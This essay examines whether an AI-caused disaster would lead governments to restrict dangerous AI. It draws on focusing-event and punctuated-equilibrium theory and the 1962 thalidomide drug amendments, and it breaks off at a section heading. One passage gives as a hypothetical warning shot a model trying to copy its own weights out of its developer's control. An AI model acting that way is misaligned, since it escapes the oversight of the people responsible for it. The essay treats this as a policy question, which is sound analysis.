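# Would a disaster make governments stop dangerous AI? Focusing events and crisis-driven regulation

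## What is the claim that a disaster would make governments stop dangerous AI?

Governments have written many of their strictest safety rules after disasters. Some writers expect that if an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused a serious disaster, governments would likewise stop or tightly restrict the dangerous kind of AI. The claim matters because many accounts of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, assume the opposite. Those accounts need a reason why anyone would deploy such a system after learning of the danger.

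The usual explanation is deployment pessimism, the view that dangerously misaligned AI will go into use despite known risks because neither companies nor governments will stop it. Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022) gives a version of this view in a speculative story. In it, officials spend the years to 2030 dealing with scams, cyberattacks and liability disputes, and are "unable to pass any foundational legislation". Long-term risks rarely reach the agenda because voters have other worries. Later, someone uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets the news as quickly as it forgets an oil spill.

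### The premises of the countercase

The countercase is the argument that governments would act once a disaster had made the hazard plain. It has four premises, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. An AI system causes a serious disaster that falls short of irreversible catastrophe.
2. The disaster becomes salient, and the public and officials blame AI for it.
3. Governments respond with decisive regulation.
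4. The rules reach the systems that could cause a catastrophe before those systems do so.

Salience is how prominent a problem is to the public and policymakers at a given time. Decisive regulation means a binding rule or order that stops a hazardous activity, or allows it only if the operator meets certain conditions. An order grounding an aircraft type qualifies, but a voluntary pledge or a commission of inquiry does not.

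The claim that a disaster would make governments stop dangerous AI depends on what political scientists call a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates Birkland's definition. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular area or community, or reveals the possibility of such harm, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw, and many disasters don't change the political agenda.

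People who write about AI risk more often speak of a warning shot, an AI-caused event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that could persuade people to act against a larger danger. Some definitions require that the event actually have an effect. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defines the term by the event's effect on a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers. The definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, includes only global catastrophes that lower existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) by making people more concerned. Under either definition, an event that changes no minds is not a warning shot, so the claim that warning shots change minds is true by definition. The claim that a disaster would make governments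 stop dangerous AI is informative only if a warning shot is defined as an event that could persuade people, whether or not it does.

A warning shot does not have to kill anyone. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes that it would be enough, for example, to catch a model clearly trying to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) out of its developer's control. Such a discovery might persuade experts, but it is much less certain that it would move voters the way a crash or a poisoning does, and most versions of the countercase assume a disaster that kills people.

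People may also blame AI for a disaster without wanting less of it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. One is backlash, meaning that the event has to produce hostility to further AI development. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for instance, a government might accept that AI made the attack possible and conclude that it should buy more AI for its defences. Another condition is that a worked-out policy with well-placed advocates is already available when the event occurs.

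The argument needs all four premises to hold, so doubts about them compound. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). These figures are illustrative, but they show how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Even if a premise failed, that would not establish deployment pessimism, because governments might act without a disaster.

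### Who has argued for it

The idea is common among people who worry about AI. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, by a critic who shares their worry and reports hearing the idea countless times, calls it the AI safety version of "regulation is written in blood".

lc (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, defended it directly in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. The post answers an analogy with COVID-19 that lc attributes to the writer David Chapman, among others: the pandemic killed millions, governments then did little to prevent the next one, and so an AI disaster would change little either. lc thought Three Mile Island, the 1979 meltdown at a US nuclear plant, a better precedent. That accident did not conclusively kill anyone, yet by lc's account the regulation that followed made new American reactors uneconomic.

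The argument is that the two cases differ in whom people can blame. People regard a pandemic as a natural event, so the only human failures they see are dull institutional ones. After an industrial accident they can punish an industry, and Google and Facebook were already popular targets. If the media could blame one company's AI laboratory for millions of deaths, lc expected a near shutdown of AI research. lc did not expect the response to be wise, and compared it to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States created new security agencies, expanded its intelligence budgets and fought, in lc's words, "a war in the wrong country".

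lc conceded a good deal, however. An AI capable of a disaster on that scale would probably also be capable of killing everyone, so lc doubted that the disaster would come in a survivable form. The post therefore defends the steps from disaster to regulation while giving up most of the first premise. When a commenter asked how a ban could slow research much, given that computing hardware is everywhere, lc replied that it would probably buy a little time.

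Another commenter listed further differences between reactors and pandemics. The United States can prevent meltdowns on its own soil through its own laws, whereas pandemics cross borders. Nuclear rules cost the country lost growth, which voters notice less than public money spent on preparedness. The commenter also had the impression that the anti-nuclear lobby was much bigger than any lobby for pandemic preparedness. lc accepted these differences as a better explanation than the original one. AI resembles both cases. Voters would be less likely to notice the costs of restricting AI companies, as with nuclear rules, but AI developed abroad would be as hard to keep out as a virus. The same commenter expected strong regulation after a large AI disaster but not after a small one, and thought small ones were more likely.

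Rob Bensinger, another participant, objected that lc's title was too confident. He found it entirely plausible that a warning shot would delay the most powerful AI, or that it would hasten it. He argued that if a warning shot did turn failure into success, it would be because civilisation had already been very close to succeeding.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert reached a similar conclusion to lc's for a different reason. Replying to Hobbhahn's story, Schubert doubted that people would forget an AI-made virus as they forget an oil spill. He argued that people understand oil spills, and that one spill gives little reason to expect a wave of others. Harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year is also evidence of what may come next, so people should react to it more strongly than the death toll alone would suggest. His argument concerns how much attention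 a disaster would get and leaves open what governments would do in response.

Schubert had made the general case in 2016, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, arguing that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and writers often fail to distinguish a prediction (this will happen) from a warning (this will happen unless someone acts). Schubert's examples include Marx's forecast of revolution and the Y2K computer bug. Commenters offered the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples, and one pointed out that settling the question would require a representative sample of past predictions, which is hard to assemble.

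Schubert also set out when societies are more likely to sleepwalk after all:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for a reaction;
- it is uncertain, or hard to observe;
- it is visible but not salient enough to override more immediate concerns;
- conflict or free-riding prevents joint action;
- the problem proves technically harder than people first thought.

Many pessimists would say that advanced AI meets all five conditions, so a person can accept Schubert's account of the bias without being optimistic about AI.

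Matthew Barnett made the broadest argument in November 2023, when he criticized what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He cited Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Joe Biden had issued two days earlier, along with the AI safety summit in Britain, a congressional hearing, and a public statement in which leading AI scientists warned of extinction. All this had happened while AI was still relatively harmless. He expected the attention to grow because capabilities would improve visibly over years, giving people time to study failures, and because politicians often listen to experts.

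He gave a 60% to 90% probability that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Regulators might, for example, have a model tested in a simulated environment or use a second model as a lie detector. He did not claim that such methods would catch every deception. He worried more about bad regulation than about no regulation, and gave the example of the 1998 US copyright law, which made it illegal to break digital locks even where the copying itself was lawful.

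Matthew Barnett's argument does not depend on a disaster. If governments act while the harm is still small, they should act even more readily after a large one, so in that respect his argument supports the countercase. His main evidence was the Biden order, which President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later, a further White House order told officials to review every policy and regulation made under the Biden order. The revocation does not refute Barnett's forecast, which runs to 2035, but it weakens the inference from early attention to lasting rules, because a new president can cancel an executive order on the first day in office.

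*Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, extends the idea that governments could act without a disaster. It argues that politicians could wait for an accident with most hazards because their own lives were not at stake, but that a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Politicians who understand this, it says, should treat it as they would the threat of war. The post's best historical comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before the first detonation. But recognising that power was not enough to bring about disarmament. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want complete disarmament but never agreed on the details.

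### The strong claim and the weak claim

These writers' predictions range from a strong claim, that governments would halt the development of dangerous AI, to a weak one, that they would regulate it somehow. lc predicts a near shutdown, which fits the strong claim, while Matthew Barnett's prediction of testing requirements is closer to the weak one. Binding tests would still count as decisive regulation if developers had to pass them before release. In the discussion under the post, lc described a range of outcomes, from the approvals that US drug regulators require of biotechnology companies to the obstacles that a new nuclear fusion company would face.

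In another LessWrong discussion, one participant gave probabilities for the strong claim, while saying they did not know enough to make the numbers meaningful. They considered a catastrophe that kills at least a million people, immediately and graphically, in or near the developed world, and that everyone clearly attributes to AI. They gave a more than 75% chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month, and a more than 50% chance that it would stop for at least a year. The person they were talking with did not expect it to stop for even a month.

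The forecaster's reasoning again depended on blame. Laboratories and governments could ignore a panel of experts who blamed misaligned AI, but a frightened public would be harder to ignore, and fear would also make leaders want to act. As a test of clear attribution, the forecaster suggested public statements from the leaders of each country with a major laboratory, including the United States and China. The forecaster thought it much less likely than not that an AI failure would meet this test within 30 years and leave both parties to a bet alive to settle it.

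Only something close to the strong claim would rebut deployment pessimism. A pessimist can accept that governments would pass some law after a disaster and still expect dangerous systems to be deployed, because the law might cover the wrong systems or lapse too soon. Even a year's halt would help only if someone used the year to make the systems safe or to set permanent limits. The weak claim is much easier to defend, and evidence for it can be mistaken for evidence for the strong one.

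### What evidence bears on each premise

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how a warning shot can lead to useful change as an open research question, and suggests historical case studies. Such cases are mainly evidence about the step from salience to decisive regulation. Thalidomide, Three Mile Island and the major air crashes show that governments can take that step, but not how often they do, because advocates of the countercase choose these examples for their outcome. Estimating how often requires counts of many disasters, including those that produced no law, and a close look at highly visible failures such as COVID-19. Comparisons between countries matter especially for the strong claim, because a halt in one country leaves laboratories elsewhere free to continue.

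Testing the premise that rules arrive in time means checking how long binding regulation took after past disasters, whether it addressed the right danger, and whether it survived. Governments may have less time to regulate AI than they had with drugs or nuclear reactors. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models, and that they may not be able to tell when this has happened.

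Real AI incidents are the most direct test of whether people notice such events and blame AI for them, though the incidents so far have been smaller than the disaster described in the countercase. The history of other technologies is least useful for judging the first premise, that AI will cause a large but survivable disaster. Whether it will depends on how AI systems develop and fail, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that a superintelligence would give no such warning.

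## Why would a disaster change policy when warnings had not?

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation specialists knew that passenger screening in the United States was lax and that attackers might rush a cockpit, as Thomas Birkland recounts in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). Congress acted on both weaknesses only after the attacks. The specialists had learned little new, but many more people were now paying attention to the problem.

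Theories of how disasters change policy start from the idea that attention is scarce. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, used the term "bounded rationality" for the limits on what people and institutions can consider at once. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) applies the idea to government. Agencies, lobbyists and think tanks all have reasons to supply Washington with information, so policymakers have plenty and must choose what to heed. They tend to focus on one or two indicators and neglect the rest until something forces them to look again. For example, despite many signs of trouble at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, policymakers treated the matter as irrelevant until the press published photographs.

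### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon developed his theory of policymaking from interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. His 1984 book described three streams, each of which runs largely independently of the others:

- **Problems** are conditions that people think the government should do something about. Officials notice them through statistics such as accident rates, through complaints about existing programmes, or through events.
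- **Proposals** are the solutions that specialists work out, often years before anyone in power wants them.
- **Politics** covers elections, changes of officials, pressure from interest groups and the public mood.

A policy window is a short period when someone can attach a proposal to a recognised problem while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, lobbyists or academics, and many have a favourite solution and are waiting for a problem to fit it.

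In Kingdon's account, a warning usually affects only the problem stream, and only weakly. A disaster makes the problem much harder to deny and can change the politics within a day. But it doesn't supply a proposal, and Kingdon thought focusing events needed to be accompanied by something else, such as ideas already in circulation or a similar event not long before.

The response to the September 2001 attacks shows how much the available proposals matter. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act that October. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years. Much of the legislation came before the official explanation of what had gone wrong. The commission that investigated the attacks was set up more than a year after them and reported in 2004, by which time Congress had also created the Department of Homeland Security.

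Later researchers have divided Kingdon's policy window in two. In the version by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, which Signé (2026) summarises in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a proposal can reach the agenda during an agenda window but needs a separate decision window to become policy. Camilla Bakken Øvald has since argued that the agenda window often produces only a commitment to act, and politicians still have to bargain over its content. If so, a government could promise strict AI rules in the week after a disaster and never agree on what they should require.

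### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. Birkland limited the term to disasters, and each condition in his definition helps explain why they affect policy as they do.

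A sudden event puts the problem on the agenda before anyone has prepared a defence. Birkland observes that events may stop focusing attention at all if they become frequent, so rarity matters too. The concentration of harm can matter more than the total. Flying is safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people at once in one place, so aviation produces more focusing events than road traffic.

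When a disaster harms a particular community, which can be a place or a group of people with a common interest, the setting also affects how shocking it is. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil on an Alaskan coast that Americans thought of as pristine. Birkland suggests that a spill in an already industrialised area would have seemed less urgent.

It also matters that the public finds out about a disaster as soon as policymakers do. Officials and companies who hear of a problem first can describe it as minor or technical before outsiders ask, but they lose that advantage when a disaster is on the evening news. By this test, an AI laboratory's private discovery that its model had tried to copy itself would not be a focusing event. It might reveal the possibility of enormous harm, but insiders would know first and could decide how to present it.

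Attention affects policy largely through organised groups. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups testified before congressional committees more often and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil companies testified less often and preferred to discuss oil spills in general. The environmental groups were trying to draw more people into the argument, which would help their side, while the companies were trying to keep it among specialists.

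The same kind of event can therefore have very different effects in different fields. Signé reports Birkland's 1998 finding that focusing events don't automatically open windows for policy change. The chance depends on how much public interest already exists, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. An accident in a field without such groups could get a lot of news coverage and still have nobody to turn that attention into a bill.

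There are organised groups on both sides of the AI debate, but their resources are unequal. Khanal and colleagues call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can influence all three streams, partly through lobbying and research funding. A 2024 study by Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the congressional agenda when people were discussing economics, but not when they were discussing ethics. Neither study concerns the aftermath of a disaster, but Schiff's suggests that the effect of public alarm about AI on Congress will depend on what people are alarmed about.

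### Policy monopolies and punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why policy in most fields hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. They argue that a government can handle thousands of subjects simultaneously only by leaving most of them to small communities of specialists, because Congress and the president can deal with just a few high-profile subjects at a time.

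Such a community sometimes becomes a policy monopoly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) defines this as a set of institutions that controls policy in one area with the support of a powerful idea or image. A policy image is the common understanding of a subject, and it combines information with emotional appeal. For years, civilian nuclear power in the United States had an image of economic progress and technical expertise, and few outsiders saw a reason to interfere.

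Paul Cairney's textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) describes how members of a policy monopoly keep others from getting involved. They present a problem as already solved, or as too dull or technical for anyone else. They also settle disagreements among themselves, because appealing to outsiders would dilute their influence. The result is negative feedback, in which pressure for change meets resistance that restores the old arrangement, much as a thermostat restores a room's temperature. Expert warnings normally arrive in these conditions and go to the people who run the existing policy.

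The policy monopoly is in danger once people dispute its image. If they associate nuclear power with danger and pollution, politicians who used to leave it to engineers feel entitled to an opinion. Opponents can also take their case from an unsympathetic agency to a court, a state government or another congressional committee. New participants bring more coverage, which attracts more participants. While this positive feedback lasts, a small change in circumstances can produce a large change in policy. The newcomers may also create new agencies, which remain after most people have lost interest.

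Federal crime policy in the late 1960s followed this pattern. As riots broke out in many cities, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972 after adjusting for inflation. Baumgartner and colleagues could not identify one of the three trends as the main cause because each reinforced the others.

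A disaster can therefore break a policy monopoly, but many small events can also add up to an abrupt change in policy. Baumgartner and Jones found that the policy monopoly over nuclear power had already collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. This makes it harder to credit a disaster with every policy change that followed it.

The theory began as an account of American politics, with its many committees, courts and state governments. Researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. In Belgium, political parties normally dominate policymaking. The scandal over police failures in the case of the child murderer Marc Dutroux disrupted that process because party leaders could not ignore the public's anger.

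### The friction model

Jones and Baumgartner turned the argument into a simulation. In each period the government receives a signal, a number representing outside pressure. It responds in full only if the new signal plus any pressure left from earlier periods exceeds a threshold, C. Below the threshold, it responds to only a fraction, λ (lambda), of the new signal, and the rest carries over. Some signals are negative, so pressure can also fall without any action.

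The following run uses invented numbers. C is 3 and λ is 0, so the government does nothing below the threshold.

| Year | New signal | Total pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 (disaster) | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The response in year 5 is more than twice the size of the disaster because the government is also responding to four years of neglected warnings. If the same disaster had come in year 1, total pressure would have been 2.0 and the government would have done nothing. On this model, warnings that seem to fail may still matter later because they add to the pressure that a disaster releases.

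Modest measures taken early can relieve enough pressure to prevent a drastic one later. With λ at 0.4, the government deals with 40% of each warning as it arrives, so total pressure in year 5 is 3.44 and the response is correspondingly smaller. With λ at 0.6, total pressure reaches only 2.96, just below the threshold, so the government deals with 60% of the disaster and makes no large reform. For AI, a series of weak laws could therefore make a halt less likely after a disaster, although real politicians might also build on weak laws to pass stronger ones.

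The main evidence for the model comes from budgets. If officials weighed many indicators fairly evenly and adjusted spending in proportion, annual changes should roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, because the sum of many separate influences tends towards that shape (the central limit theorem). Jones and Baumgartner illustrated this by adding together five irregular series of random numbers. With equal weights, the total's kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values contribute to its spread, was 2.94, close to the normal curve's 3. When they gave one series 80% of the weight, as a policymaker fixated on a single indicator might, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

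Annual changes in actual US budgets are far from a normal curve. Baumgartner and colleagues plotted the changes, after inflation, in sixty categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Most were tiny. Moderate changes were scarcer than a normal curve would predict, and very large ones were much more common, a pattern statisticians call fat tails. The friction model produces a similar shape. In a run of a million periods with C at 3 and λ at 0.4, the kurtosis was about 3 for the signals and about 371 for the responses.

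However, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2006), in *Are Political Systems Poised between the "Order" of Friction and the "Chaos" of Urgency?*, compared the simulation with budgets from seven countries and several sets of state and local governments, and found that most of the real budgets had even fatter tails. Very large changes became rare much more slowly as their size increased than they did in the simulation. The researchers concluded that friction alone could not explain the largest jumps, and suggested that a sense of urgency spreads from person to person, though they could not confirm this directly. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, also argue that friction works together with cascades, in which political actors imitate one another, and add that researchers have largely neglected the cascades.

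The budget evidence has other weaknesses. Scholars disagree about how best to measure fat tails (reviewed in Workman and Thomas 2024). More seriously, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) point out in *How budgets change* that nearly all the tests pool annual changes and ignore their order. Such tests can show that large jumps are common, but not that pressure had built up beforehand, which is the central idea of the friction model. Budgets also measure only spending, and a government can double an agency's funding after a disaster without giving it the power to stop anything.

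### Attention, law and the direction of change

Data on other parts of the policy process are more relevant to regulation. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) compared 15 sets of data, including congressional hearings, newspaper coverage, new laws, budgets, elections and stock market returns. In all of them, extreme changes were more common than a normal distribution would predict, especially where an institution made collective action harder. Newspaper coverage, hearings and bill introductions followed events more smoothly than laws and budgets did. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that resistance to change also increased in the later stages of policymaking in Belgium and Denmark.

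The theory therefore gives more reason to expect attention after a disaster than to expect new law. A committee can hold a hearing without the agreement of the other chamber or the president, whereas a statute normally needs both. Many events will be large enough to cause hearings but too small to cause legislation. An emergency order should also be easier to obtain than a new law, because an agency that already has the legal power can issue one without a new legislative majority. So whether anyone has such a power over AI systems may matter as much as the size of the disaster.

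The theory also doesn't predict which direction policy will move. The friction model applies equally to cuts and increases, and drawing more people into a dispute doesn't always help those who wanted change. Virginie Guiraudon's studies of immigration policy in Europe, which Baumgartner and colleagues cite, found that groups who lose in a narrow venue can lose even more heavily in a wider one. After Three Mile Island, an accident that caused no visible damage, supporters of nuclear power told Congress that the reactor's backup systems had worked. If someone shut down an AI system halfway through a disaster, its developer could make a similar argument.

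Birkland now claims less for focusing events than he once did. In his 2019 paper, a conference draft, he called Kingdon's definition too broad because it includes symbols and personal experiences, which do not happen at a definite time and place. He also called his own earlier theory "rather mechanistic". It assumed a fairly orderly sequence in which an event draws attention to a problem, people investigate, the cause becomes clearer, and policy improves. In his early models, he measured how much the agenda grew after an event, using figures such as deaths and property damage, but did not examine what people said about it.

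A disaster can prompt many different explanations. The hijackers in 2001 had carried simple weapons through security and forced their way into cockpits, but the debate that followed also covered bomb detectors, controls on airport staff and most of the other concerns that aviation specialists already had. After two students murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, music, parents and a shortage of money for prevention programmes. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security, a response shaped at least as much by the few measures it could adopt as by the causes of the shooting. The constitution limits Congress's control over entertainment, local authorities run the schools, and the gun lobby was strong enough to block restrictions on guns.

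Agreement about the cause might not have helped either. Birkland argues that some ambiguity leaves room for compromise, and that opponents may resist harder when they can see exactly what a disaster implies for them. He thinks the long series of American mass shootings may be an example.

Birkland ended with hypotheses for others to test. Attention and the number of proposed remedies should both rise after an event. The remedies should then become fewer as people discover which are unconstitutional, too expensive or politically hopeless. Advocates of change therefore need to put forward their ideas at once, while defenders of existing policy can often win by waiting. A focusing event does not guarantee change, and Birkland writes that at most it can break a deadlock or speed up a trend that was already under way.

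He also warned that scholars tend to study fields in which disasters are common, and may therefore be choosing cases in which events matter. In aviation, an experienced community usually learns little new from an accident, but the first large AI disaster would probably reveal a good deal about how such systems fail. Birkland's argument implies that this could prolong the dispute over attribution, because more information does not necessarily make a cause less ambiguous.

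## How did thalidomide lead to the 1962 US drug amendments?

In 1962 the United States rewrote its drug law after a disaster that had mostly happened in other countries. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, never went on general sale in the United States because an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to clear it. A law that Congress had passed after a mass poisoning in 1937 gave her the power to refuse.

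### The 1937 poisonings and the 1938 Act

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without testing it. From 1933 the FDA worked with Congress on a stronger law, but the bills stalled.

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the poisonings that ended the delay. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. The firm's chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was toxic, although published studies had already indicated that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

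The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. With help from local officials and doctors, they recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons, so less than six gallons had caused all the deaths. Selling a toxic, untested drug was legal, and the FDA could seize the product only because its label was false. The word "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it.

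President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. According to FDA's *Part II*, the public outcry pushed the stalled bill through Congress and reshaped its drug provisions. The Act (reproduced by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018) barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until they had an application in effect, with full reports of safety tests. The government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or left too little information to judge, so the company had to show that the drug was safe.

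The Act had two weaknesses that mattered later. An application took effect automatically on the 60th day unless the government postponed or refused it. The Act also required the government to exempt drugs that qualified experts were using only for research.

### Kefauver's bill and Kelsey's refusal

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly out of concern about high prices. John Swann, the FDA's historian, recounts in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that a former company executive complained to the senators that advertisements were misleading and some products did not work. The 1938 Act did not explicitly require drugs to be effective.

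In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill to lower prices and give the FDA more control over drug research. The drug industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of his own party opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. In Kingdon's terms, Kefauver had a problem and a proposal, but the politics were against him. By the summer of 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved only a weakened version.

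Meanwhile, in September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati had applied to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. The drug came from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal and was on sale in dozens of countries. People took it to help them sleep, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It seemed almost impossible to overdose on, unlike the barbiturates it competed with.

The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. She found that the evidence consisted more of testimonials than of rigorous clinical studies and lacked data on the effects of long-term use. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. Merrell complained to her superiors and threatened to go to the commissioner, but her colleagues supported her.

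Early in 1961 Kelsey learned of a report in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to peripheral neuritis, a painful condition of the nerves in the hands and feet. During the Second World War she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, so she asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. She had reason to suspect a danger, but nobody had yet connected the drug with birth defects.

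By then, doctors in several countries were seeing clusters of phocomelia, a rare condition in which a baby's hands or feet grow directly from the shoulders or hips. People suggested heredity, pollution and nuclear radiation as causes, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz identified thalidomide as the cause, and an Australian doctor independently reached the same conclusion. The drug soon came off the German market, and Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962.

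### From the newspaper story to the signing

Members of Congress heard about thalidomide months before they acted. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had seen affected babies in Europe. She described them to Kelsey and a colleague in April 1962 and later to Congress. A couple of press reports appeared, but Swann says newspapers did not grasp the scale of the disaster.

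Kefauver and his staff then leaked the story to the *Washington Post*, which ran Morton Mintz's article on its front page on 15 July 1962. The article credited Kelsey's "skepticism and stubbornness" with preventing the birth of hundreds or even thousands of children without arms or legs, and newspapers across the country picked it up. Thousands of Americans were still taking thalidomide, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, eight months after it was withdrawn from sale in Germany and Britain.

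Merrell had used the exemption for research to supply thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. The FDA had assumed this was an ordinary trial involving a few dozen doctors. In August 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned at a press conference that the pills might still be in people's medicine cabinets.

Kennedy now backed a stronger law. On 3 August he sent the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee amendments that he called "essential to strengthen" the bill (*Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 1962). The Senate passed the bill unanimously. *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous* reports that senators added authority to require animal tests but defeated Kefauver's attempt to lower prices. The House approved the final text by 347 votes to 0 on 4 October (Voteview,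 *Key Vote 87th Congress*). Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the *Post* article.

Thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide and an unknown number of stillbirths, according to Swann. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number of affected children above 10,000, in 46 countries. The United States had about 17 cases. Roughly seven involved pills parents brought from abroad, and the other ten came from Merrell's supposed research.

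### What changed in law

Congress called the new law the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. Its most important changes for new drugs were these:

| Subject | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | Automatic after 60 days unless the government intervened | Only after the government approves the drug |
| What a company must show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Research on patients | Exempt from the application rules if qualified experts carried it out | Still exempt, but the government can require animal tests and records, and doctors must seek consent, with exceptions |
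| Removing a drug from sale | After notice and a hearing | Immediately, if there is an imminent hazard to public health |

Before 1962, a drug could go on the market if an overworked reviewer did nothing for 60 days. The new law required the government to approve a drug before it could be sold, so delay now kept it off the market. The government had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing.

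To prove that a drug worked, a company needed "substantial evidence", which the law defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. These studies compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, to separate the drug's effect from ordinary recovery. As the FDA came to apply the law, this usually meant assigning patients to the two groups at random and not telling patients or doctors who had received the drug.

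The consent rule was weaker. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless the doctors thought this was not feasible or was against the patients' interests. Doctors who wanted to run a trial could therefore decide for themselves that an exception applied.

The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, a member of the cabinet, could issue an emergency order suspending a drug's approval immediately, and could not delegate this power. The company could demand a quick hearing afterwards, but the drug would already be off the market.

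The amendments were more lenient toward drugs already on sale. For two years, the government could not withdraw an existing approval solely for lack of evidence that the drug worked. Some older drugs that had never needed an application were exempt from the new effectiveness requirement for their existing uses.

The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes the review that followed. In June 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to examine about 3,400 formulations it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. Thirty panels of six experts finished three years later and found that only 12% of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then had to act on the findings, often against companies that went to court. By 1984 it had completed 98% of the work and concluded that about a third of the drugs were ineffective.

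The remaining cases have lasted far longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a group of hormone products dated 27 May 2026, more than 63 years after Kennedy signed the law. Five proceedings are still open, including one on amphetamines, and the drugs involved can stay on sale until those proceedings close.

### Why this disaster produced a law

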